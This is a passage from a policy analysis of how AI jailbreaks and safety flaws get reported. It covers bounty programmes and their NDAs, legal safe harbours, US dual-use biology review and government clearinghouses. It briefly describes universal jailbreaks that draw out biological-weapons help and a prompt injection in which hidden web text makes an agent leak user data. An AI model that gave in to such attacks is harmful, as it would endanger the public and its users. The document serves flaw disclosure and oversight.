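The department can withdraw this policy, which does not stop companies from suing or states from prosecuting under their own laws. The policy also applies to security flaws, and a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen may not count as one.

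Finders therefore want written permission from the company. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* argues that unclear law makes this permission essential. HackerOne earns money when companies set up bounties, but its legal argument is sound because written permission makes it much harder to claim that the access was unauthorised.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which extends safe harbor protection to people who study unsafe or unintended behaviour in models. It protects people who test a company's products only if that company has adopted it.

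### Copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A researcher who gets past the encryption on a car's software to look for flaws could break this law even if they own the car. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office, and one of them covers good-faith security research.

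IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Office refused in 2024 to add an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, such as tests for bias. The Office found that the obstacles to this research came from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the head of the Office added that many of the issues raised went beyond the powers of the Librarian of Congress and might be for Congress or other agencies.

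The refusal to grant an exemption probably made little difference to people who test chatbots. Even with an exemption, a company could have closed their accounts for breaking the terms of use, and typing an unusual request into a chatbot probably doesn't break a digital lock anyway. An exemption would have mattered more to researchers who need direct access to protected software.

In the next round, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which has met opposition (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The exemption for security research should therefore continue until October 2030. The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must send their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. An exemption for AI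 research would remove one legal risk, but developers could still close researchers' accounts.

### A safe harbour in statute

Since February 2023, Belgian law has protected people who look for flaws in computer systems from criminal liability, whether or not the company has agreed to the test. To qualify, they must not intend to defraud or harm anyone, and must do only what is necessary and proportionate to prove the flaw. Under the current version of the law, from 2024, they must also notify both the organisation responsible for the system and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, a government agency, within 24 hours of the discovery, and send a full report within 72 hours. They may publish only with the agency's consent.

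A Belgian finder therefore has to tell the government about a flaw to be sure of protection, while an American bounty hunter may have to promise not to tell the government. The Belgian rule also makes clear which agency to call, but it carries the same risk as China's reporting rules because the agency learns of flaws before anybody has fixed them.

The Belgian law would help less with AI. Legislators wrote it for weaknesses in computer systems, so it may not cover a prompt that gets weapons advice from a chatbot otherwise working normally. Many of the servers that run the leading models are also in other countries, where Belgian law gives no protection.

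Britain has no comparable defence. In July 2026 members of the House of Lords criticised the government for leaving one out of a cybersecurity bill. The government replied that the defence belonged in a National Security Bill, which it had not yet published, according to *Policy Pulse*.

### The AI programmes

In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made its GPT-5.5 model answer five questions about dangerous biology. The prompt had to work in a new chat without setting off the moderation system. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

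In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme, doubled the reward to $50,000 and extended it to GPT-5.6 and later models. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign an NDA.

OpenAI offers more for the worst ordinary security flaws than for a universal biological jailbreak. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the company raised its maximum to $172,000 in November. That figure includes bonuses and applies only to exceptional findings. Other critical flaws in its main products earn a base reward of up to $30,000, so the jailbreak pays better than most of them.

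OpenAI (2026) also opened a public safety bounty in March, mainly for attacks on AI agents, models that act on a user's behalf. For example, an attacker might hide text in a web page that makes an agent leak its user's data. To qualify, such an attack must work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are outside the programme's scope, but OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

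Anthropic has also run bounties for universal jailbreaks related to weapons. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a 2025 round that tested classifiers before their release, with rewards of up to $25,000. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a rule that forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's express consent.

Anthropic's terms for cyber jailbreaks are much more open. In July 2026, after the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, the company launched a programme that takes reports from anyone, requires no NDA and pays no bounties. Finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

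| Programme | What it accepts | Payment | Whom the finder may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks, from accepted applicants | Up to $50,000 | Nobody outside the programme, under an NDA |
| Anthropic weapons bounty | Universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from accepted applicants | Up to $25,000 in the 2025 round | Nobody outside the programme without express consent |
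| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | None | Other affected developers; the public after coordinating the timing |
| Anthropic security bounty | Flaws in code and infrastructure, not jailbreaks | Depends on the flaw | Third parties and the public after written confirmation; other companies about similar flaws in their services |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because the Fable 5 affair put it under pressure, not because these jailbreaks are less dangerous. A better reason may also be that defenders can use news of a cyber jailbreak to protect their systems, while few people can do anything useful with a method for getting help with a biological weapon. This would justify keeping the method secret, but it doesn't explain why finders can't say that a jailbreak existed after Anthropic has fixed it.

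Most other developers don't pay for jailbreaks or offer a proper way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, if they have any at all. Google relies on feedback tools inside its products. When the two researchers tried the thumbs-down button, they got no acknowledgement and had no way to describe the method behind a harmful answer.

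In August they also called for programmes that stay open all year instead of for a month or two. OpenAI's permanent bio bounty meets this demand only for biology and only for people OpenAI accepts. It does not meet their demand for narrower NDAs.

### Whether a participant may tell a government

A participant in OpenAI's bio bounty apparently needs OpenAI's consent to tell a government about a finding. An NDA that covers all "findings" would cover even the fact that someone had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's weapons bounty also requires consent. A participant who described a jailbreak to the Treasury Secretary, as Andy Jassy did in June, would risk a lawsuit and exclusion from the programme.

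Participants in Anthropic's cyber programme have no NDA to stop them from reporting to a government agency. They must coordinate public disclosure, but a confidential call to an agency is not public. A researcher who has never joined a bounty has no NDA either, but may have broken the developer's terms of use by testing the model and has no safe harbour. Joining a bounty that requires an NDA can therefore give a researcher firmer permission to test but less freedom to report.

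Several American laws limit gagging clauses, but they protect reports of wrongdoing. They may not cover a report that a model can be jailbroken, because selling such a model is not usually illegal. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, for example, forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the Commission's staff, including by threatening to enforce an NDA.

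The rule also applies outside employment. In January 2024 the Commission fined J.P. Morgan Securities $18 million over agreements that restricted what its clients could report. So if a bounty participant reported a universal jailbreak and the developer then assured investors that it knew of none, the participant could probably tell the Commission. Such a complaint is more plausible now that Anthropic has applied to sell shares to the public. But the rule would not let the participant send the jailbreak to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, just because it was dangerous.

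A provision on trade secrets, 18 USC 1833(b), covers more agencies and more kinds of wrongdoing. Individuals are immune from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But the finder must still suspect a violation. The provision mentions only liability under trade-secret law, so a developer might still sue for breach of the NDA.

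Both rules protect individuals, so a company such as Amazon could not rely on them for its own reports. California's SB 53 bans gagging clauses only for certain safety staff at the developer, not for outside bounty participants.

A court might refuse to enforce an NDA against a finder who had privately warned an agency about a grave danger, since American judges can decline to enforce contracts that conflict with public policy. But the finder would not know whether the court would enforce the NDA until after being sued. An agency with subpoena power could also demand the information, and many NDAs allow disclosures that the law compels, but the agency would first have to learn that the finding existed.

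### The case for confidentiality and the case against

Developers have a good reason to demand some secrecy, because a bounty invites strangers to produce the prompts that developers most want to keep from criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let NDAs keep covering full prompts and harmful answers.

They object that the present agreements go further than safety requires. The developer grades each submission, often by unpublished criteria, and the NDA bars the finder from showing the submission to anyone else. If OpenAI rejected a valid jailbreak, the finder could not ask an outside biologist for a second opinion. Users of Hacker News, a technology forum, complained about this when OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty.

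NDAs may also discourage the people the bounties are meant to attract. One forum user, who said the subject was close to their interests, wrote that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report for Anthropic, has asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". These comments don't show how many skilled testers stay away, and OpenAI has not had to abandon the requirement.

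Secrecy can even make a jailbreak look less serious. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July includes, among other things, a score for how easily an attacker could discover a method, and a method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero. This makes sense as an estimate of immediate risk, but a developer could lower the rating of a flaw in its own product by requiring silence.

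Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting finders describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also propose exceptions to NDAs for reports to government bodies and to other developers whose models have the same weakness.

The exception for governments would weaken secrecy only slightly. A finder could tell an agency which model failed, when, and for what type of request, without including the prompt. The agency could then ask the developer for the details. It would need the method from the finder only if it wanted to reproduce the jailbreak on its own.

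The exception for other developers is more awkward, because it lets finders tell a company's rivals about a weakness that they could mention to customers. But only those rivals can fix their own models, and Anthropic already accepts this in its cyber programme. The developers could also warn each other directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to share such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but each company decides what to pass on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use the agreement.

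### The 2025 proposal and what came of it

Researchers had long been asking for legal protection. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review which found that none of seven leading developers fully protected outside testers. Many AI companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

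In 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors published a fuller plan, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It begins with a standard AI Flaw Report, as Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The finder identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and says which policy the flaw violates. For harmful answers, the finder should also say how often they appear, since a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth.

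Under the plan, developers would promise not to take legal action unless they had evidence that a researcher had broken published rules for testing. The burden of proof would therefore fall on the company, unlike under Anthropic's "sole determination" wording. Developers would also accept anonymous reports and pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone affected, including government agencies, and set the date for publication. Finders would not have to choose between telling the developer and telling the government, because it could inform both.

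Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that the paper also recommends that governments buying AI systems favour those that outsiders have evaluated. This would give developers a commercial reason to allow outside evaluation. The authors' employers had interests on several sides. They included Google and Microsoft, which would have to receive the reports, and HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which sell bounty services.

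Parts of the plan now exist. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and others released in July 2026, provides the standard form. At its launch, Zhu and colleagues said it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Carnegie Mellon University says the tool can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center. HackerOne's AI safe harbour provides the legal promise for companies that want it, and joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies recommends similar wording, though neither binds anyone.

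Developers have been slowest to adopt the parts of the plan that would limit their own control. OpenAI's safety bounty covers more types of flaw than a traditional security programme but excludes jailbreaks. Its bio bounty accepts jailbreaks but requires a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's cyber programme comes closest to the plan, but it covers only one model and one type of harm.

### Who may take part

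Bounty programs limit who can be paid, which works as a crude conflict-of-interest policy. Companies commonly exclude their own staff. Microsoft's bounty terms have long barred current and recent employees, contractors and their close relatives. This removes the temptation for an engineer to leave a flaw in a product and have a friend collect the reward. Employees can still report flaws through their managers, so the company doesn't lose the information.

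Anthropic's security bounty bars people on sanctions lists and residents of countries under US sanctions, and it does not pay for attacks that involve an insider. Its terms include no rules on competitors, investors or customers, so a researcher at Amazon or OpenAI could take part under the same conditions as a student.

Excluding competitors from payment would achieve little, because $50,000 is trivial to a company if its report might stop a rival's product launch. Refusing their reports would be worse, since competitors employ many of the people best able to find a jailbreak. It would be more useful to ask finders who they work for and attach the answer to their reports. OpenAI already asks applicants to its bio bounty for their affiliation, but the program's published terms do not provide for sharing it with a government along with a finding.

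## Institutional review of dual-use life-science research

In American biology, scientists report their own experiments to a committee at their institution, usually before they start, whereas bug bounties rely on outsiders to test a finished product. The committees look for dual-use research of concern, meaning work whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. For example, a study of how bird flu spreads might help health agencies prepare for a pandemic, but someone might also use it to start one.

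### The 2014 procedure

The United States Government (2014) set out the basic procedure in a policy that took effect in September 2015. It covered institutions that received federal money for life-science research and worked with any of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu. They had to review all such work, even if a company or charity paid for it. A university virologist planning a bird-flu study would have gone through these steps:

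1. The virologist tells the university's "institutional review entity", a committee of at least five people, as soon as the work involves a listed agent. The notice includes the virologist's own view on whether the work could produce any of seven effects, such as making the virus spread more easily or resist treatment.
2. The committee checks that view. If it expects any of the effects, it assesses the risks and decides whether the project is dual-use research of concern. The policy sets no deadline for this.
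3. Within 30 days of the review, the university tells the agency that funds the work. It must do so even if the committee has decided that the project is not of concern.
4. If the project is of concern, the university has 90 days from that decision to send the agency a draft risk-mitigation plan, which covers both how the virologist will do the work and how the results will come out.
5. The agency responds within 30 days of receiving the draft and should settle the plan within 60.

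The virologist should not do the work until the agency has approved the plan. After that, the committee reviews the plan at least once a year, and the university reports any changes within 30 days.

A project could therefore wait five months after the committee's decision for an approved plan. The delay does little harm if the experiment hasn't begun, but Fable 5 had already been public for three days when the government acted.

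Two features of the procedure favoured letting work proceed. If the committee decided that none of the seven effects applied, the review ended and the university did not have to tell the agency. Scientists could appeal if the committee classed their work as being of concern, but the policy provided no appeal when the committee cleared a project.

The government relied on institutions because they know their own research best. Legislators later gave a similar reason for requiring AI developers to report on their own models.

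### The rules in force now

In May 2024 the Biden administration replaced the older rules with a single policy covering dual-use research and pathogens altered in ways that could make them more likely to cause a pandemic. Both the institution and a federal department had to review research on the altered pathogens. COGR, an association of research universities, wrote that the policy "vastly expands" the number of agents and experiments that need review.

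The policy took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also suspended federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a biological agent more harmful properties.

Officials missed the deadline by more than ten months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the health department's preparedness agency (ASPR), confirms that the White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026 and that it replaces the 2024 one. The new policy (United States Government, 2026) also replaces the oversight set up in 2012, 2014 and 2017, so the 2014 procedure is no longer in force, though much of its structure survives.

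The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It drops the list of agents and defines this research as work with any biological agent that could produce one of seven outcomes with "significant negative societal consequences". These outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects listed in 2014. Scientists who apply for federal life-science money must attest in writing whether their proposal meets or might meet the definition. If it might, the scientist and the institution's committee send the agency an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the work, it then asks for a full assessment and a plan to keep the research from becoming dangerous.

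A new federal panel, the "independent third-party review body", examines those documents and should make a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 days in urgent cases. The funding agency makes the final decision.

Under the policy, if a project unexpectedly turns out to be possible dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that fail to recognise and report this can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

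Much of this review system is not yet operating. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main federal funder of medical research, keeps flagged projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes for its researchers, still listed no such requirements and advised institutions to keep watching for them.

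Scientists have given the policy mixed reviews, and even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that its vague wording will confuse people about what the government will fund (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues heard the same complaint about definitions of dangerous AI capabilities. A list of 15 agents is easy to apply but misses anything new, while a test based on consequences can cover new things but depends on the judgement of whoever applies it.

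### Who must step aside

American biology has more explicit conflict-of-interest rules than cybersecurity. They apply to scientists and to three kinds of committee. One of these, the institutional biosafety committee, checks the safety of work with engineered genetic material under the NIH Guidelines. Universities often use the same people for this review and the local dual-use review, as the 2014 policy allowed.

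| Person or body | Conflict rule | Outside members |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional review entity, 2014 policy | Members step aside if they are involved in the project or have a direct financial interest, but may give specific information the committee requests | None required |
| Institutional review entity, 2026 policy | The institution ensures that members have no conflicts with the research they review | Encouraged to include local residents |
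| Federal review body, 2026 policy | The body names its members and confirms that they have no conflicts | Officials and experts in many fields |
| Institutional biosafety committee, NIH Guidelines | Members take no part in reviewing or approving a project if they have worked on it, expect to, or have a direct financial interest, except to give information the committee requests | At least two of five or more members have no other tie to the institution |
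| Scientist with a federal health grant, 42 CFR Part 50 | Discloses significant financial interests to the institution | Not applicable |

Virginia Tech's *Policy Addressing Conflict of Interest for Members* and University of Kansas Medical Center's *committee membership* restate the biosafety rules, which come from the NIH Guidelines. The two outside members represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Virginia Tech also counts involvement in potentially competing work as a conflict. Such a rule would matter for AI because a competitor may be one of the few organisations able to judge a finding.

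Scientists must disclose a financial interest in a publicly traded company if the payments they received from it over the past 12 months and the value of their shares in it together exceed $5,000. For a private company, they must disclose payments above $5,000 or any shares, so a grant-holder who owned a single share in Anthropic before its public offering would have to disclose it if it related to their work. The interests of a spouse and dependent children count too. The institution then decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the research.

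These rules barely cover the institution's own interests. The disclosure rule excludes the salary a university pays its scientists, and "direct financial interest" probably doesn't cover a committee member whose department would benefit from a colleague's grant. But the university receives overhead payments with federal grants, and a famous result helps it recruit staff and raise money. Every employee on its committee therefore works for an organisation that gains if the project goes ahead, and recusing individual members cannot remove that conflict.

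The 2014 policy let institutions use an outside committee, including a commercial one. This avoids having colleagues judge each other, but a company that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as does a hired AI evaluator. Penalties give institutions a reason to be strict. Under both policies, an institution that committed a violation could lose federal money for its other life-science work, so a careful administrator may prefer to stop one doubtful project.

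The 2026 rule may cover more than the old one because it bars all "conflicts of interest", but the policy does not define the term. The agencies that fund the research set up the federal review body, so it is independent of the university but not of the government.

NIH also proposed changes to biosafety committees in a draft policy of August 2026, summarised in NIH (2026). One member could approve certain lower-risk experiments on the committee's behalf, and institutions would have to post the committee's current membership and all incident reports on their websites. Outsiders could then check who was reviewing whom, which is more useful when a single person can approve an experiment. NIH was still considering the draft in late November.

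### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. NIH had helped fund both. The U.S. government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity what to do only after the teams had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

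In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board had no power to stop publication. The journals were willing to consider cuts if the government set up a way to send the full details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but it did not do so in time.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. It said that the revised papers were clearer and that it had received new information about the disease and security. The government released its first policy on dual-use research on the day the meeting opened. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted him an export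 licence to send it.

Michael Osterholm, a board member who directs an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full. In an April letter to NIH, he complained that the agenda and speakers at the second meeting had favoured publication and produced the outcome. He also objected that some of the experts who advised the board ran laboratories doing the same kind of work, so the decision would affect them directly.

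NIH rejected the charge of bias. The board's stated reasons partly support NIH, since members had new evidence and different papers to consider. Six members also voted no on one paper, so dissent was possible. But neither point addresses the complaint about the speakers. NIH had paid for the research and ran the board's office, which gave it an interest in showing that the work was worth doing and safe to publish.

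A recusal rule for voting members would not have solved this, because Osterholm complained about the witnesses and the people who invited them. Experts on a narrow subject nearly always have some stake in it, and excluding them would have left the board less informed. NIH could instead have asked each speaker to declare their interests and invited more specialists who did not work on flu. In June 2026 the officials deciding on Fable 5 had a worse version of this problem, because they heard from at least five companies that the public still cannot identify.

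### How well self-reporting has worked

The system depends on scientists recognising that their own work is dangerous. According to the University of Michigan, its review under the 2026 policy still begins with scientists answering questions on a proposal form, and certain answers trigger a self-assessment that goes to the biosafety staff. If a scientist misjudges the questions on the form, the biosafety staff may never get the chance to correct the mistake.

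In January 2023, GAO, the congressional audit agency, found a similar weakness at the federal level. Under rules from 2017, agencies had to refer a proposal to the health department for extra review if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. GAO reported that the department had not explained the phrase, so agencies might fail to refer some proposals.

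Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of the system, notes that the department's panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. It also complains that the panel never examined NIH-funded coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH has disputed that those experiments met the definition. A low number of referrals could mean that such research is rare or that agencies failed to refer it, and determining which would require examining the proposals that the panel never saw.

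Under the 2026 policy, the federal review body may audit up to 25% of the attestations in which scientists said their work was not dangerous. If it chose them at random, it could estimate how many cases the system misses. The policy also defines "potential" to include outcomes that experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood" and exclude those they think possible but highly unlikely. That answers part of GAO's criticism, although experts may still disagree about what is trivial.

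There is less evidence about the institutional committees. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred biosafety committees for their minutes and reported that many had poor records or rarely met. The group wanted stricter oversight, and its survey predates the current rules. Since June 2025 the committees have had to post their minutes online, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, so outsiders can now read them without having to request them.

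More recently, Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) found that biosafety practitioners considered the 2024 policy unclear and wanted more federal guidance. Practitioners stand to benefit somewhat from rules that are easier to apply, but their complaint matches GAO's. None of this evidence measures how much misuse the reviews have prevented, which would be hard to establish even with perfect records.

GAO also reported in 2017 that the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with the most dangerous pathogens, was not fully separate from the laboratories it oversaw. The health and agriculture departments ran the programme and also had their own laboratories. An AI testing centre in the Commerce Department would have a similar conflict of interest if it had to judge a model that the department had built or promoted.

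### The DNA-screening disclosure

Microsoft researchers handled a dangerous finding differently, outside the official review system. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for part of a toxin or dangerous virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts how this screening began as a voluntary industry practice after scientists built poliovirus from chemicals in 2002. In 2023, a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software often failed to recognise them. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

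The researchers handled the finding much as a security team would handle a serious software flaw, by privately telling DNA companies, developers of screening software and US officials. The researchers and the companies then spent months updating the screening software and testing the updates together. The updated software caught, on average, about 97% of the designs most likely to remain dangerous.

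*Science* published the work in October 2025, about two years after the research began. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days before it discloses a software flaw, but the longer delay was reasonable here because several companies needed the fix and the public could do nothing to protect itself.

The paper leaves out the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva non-profit, holds them and controls access. Applicants explain who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and experts review each request. More hazardous material has stricter access conditions. This gives qualified researchers the selective access that officials failed to arrange for the bird-flu papers in 2012.

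The participants had little reason to oppose each other. Microsoft develops AI tools for biology but was not trying to sell a rival DNA-screening service, and the DNA companies could fix the problem without withdrawing their products. Some co-authors worked for companies whose software the team tested, so they had an interest in reporting that the fix worked well. It is less clear whether the same process would work if a finding threatened one company's main product and helped another's.

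The fix also protects only orders placed with companies that screen. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) pointed out that the government was supposed to revise its screening framework within 90 days of the May 2025 order, and that over 400 days had passed without a clear result. A new national policy has since appeared, and NIH guidance of 13 November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow it, starting by July 2027. The requirement does not cover customers without federal funding.

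### What would carry over to AI

Life-science review mostly happens before the work begins, while many AI findings come after release. A committee at Anthropic could have reviewed the plan to release Fable 5, but not a jailbreak that Amazon had yet to discover. The biology system also has no role for outsiders who find a problem. Scientists report their own projects, and neither the 2014 nor the 2026 policy covers what a university should do if a rival laboratory tells it that one of the university's experiments is dangerous.

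The 24-hour rule for unexpected results is a closer fit for AI. If a developer discovered partway through training that its model could design weapons, the same rule would require it to stop and tell an agency within a day. California's SB 53 imposes no such duty unless the discovery also counts as a critical safety incident. The rule would be less effective for a model already on the market, because halting research does not withdraw the model. After a safeguard failure, the developer would need to notify the agency quickly and then fix the safeguard or limit access. Like other reporting duties, the rule could discourage developers from looking for dangers, so it would also need to specify which tests they must run.

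The government influences biology research mainly through funding, which gives it much less influence over AI. Private investors pay for most frontier models, so a developer can usually ignore conditions attached to research grants. Even in biology, the 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow it, though refusing may affect their eligibility for future grants and contracts. The government says it needs new legislation to stop dangerous privately funded work. It could put similar conditions in its contracts for AI services, but a company that didn't need the sales could decline them.

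Contract terms can still create a strong incentive to tell the truth. The 2026 policy requires grant recipients to accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets private parties sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment and keep part of any money recovered. An employee or competitor who knows that an attestation is false could therefore profit from exposing it. The same clause in an AI contract might expose information that a developer wanted to hide, but it would give the finder another commercial stake in reporting it.

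The 2014 recusal rule would transfer more easily. It lets someone with a conflict of interest supply facts when the committee asks but keeps that person out of the decision. In the June dispute, this rule would have had Amazon explain what it found and Anthropic explain what it had tested, with neither grading the severity. But a developer would struggle to staff its own committee under this rule, because many employees at AI companies own shares in their employer. It would have to bring in outsiders. Two outsiders among five members, as in the biosafety committees, would not be enough if the other three held shares.

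The rules for biology research also leave a gap for AI used in biology. The 2026 policy covers proposals to make a dangerous agent designed by a computer, but it does not prohibit purely computational research, including building the design software, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor such research instead. The policy therefore gives an AI company little guidance on whom to tell if it discovers that its model can help design a pathogen.

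The company may also have a legal reason to keep quiet. Hersman (2026), a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency who now works at GovAI, writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that government and industry have no established way to share findings about biological risks from AI. Hersman also warns that export-control laws restrict information that could help spread weapons. A developer that passes on a controlled finding could face civil or criminal penalties, so its lawyers may advise against reporting it. Tiered access like Microsoft's would limit who sees the dangerous details but would not authorize the developer to send them.

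## Which government body receives a report and how it judges severity

Someone who wants to report a jailbreak to the US government could approach at least five bodies: the Commerce Department's testing centre CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws, or a White House task force that began work in October 2026. None appears to run a public channel for jailbreak reports or to have published a scale for judging a jailbreak's severity.

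### The Treasury's clearinghouse

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to join. The clearinghouse's tasks all concern software vulnerabilities. It coordinates scanning to avoid duplicate work, checks that flaws are real, and helps distribute patches in order of urgency. A jailbreak doesn't fit these tasks well, because users have no patch to install.

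The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). According to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, officials worked with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, home of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), on VINTS, a platform where outsiders can report flaws found with AI. The launch announcement does not mention jailbreaks (White House, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, 2026). If a jailbroken model found a new flaw in a hospital's booking system, Gold Eagle could handle the flaw but would have no stated role in handling the jailbreak.

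Gold Eagle has limits even for software. It coordinates repairs but doesn't order them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. The Congressional Research Service warned that attackers might target such data, and noted that the Treasury had not requested 2027 funding specifically for the clearinghouse. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

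Reporting a flaw may also be risky for the organisation that has it. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer who warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by doing so. The Treasury houses one of the main bank regulators, so a bank would be describing its weaknesses to the department that supervises it.

On 12 November the administration's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). At the time, a 2015 law that shields companies from some lawsuits when they share data on cyber threats was close to expiring.

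### Voluntary testing under Section 3

Section 3 of the order covers only the testing of AI models. It gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and developers may choose to let the government examine these before release.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. That limit applies only to Section 3, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 under separate export powers. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a finder could not use it to sue an agency for ignoring a report.

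Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials presented the testing framework to leading AI companies on 4 August and that the companies agreed to it. The government does not plan to publish the framework. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

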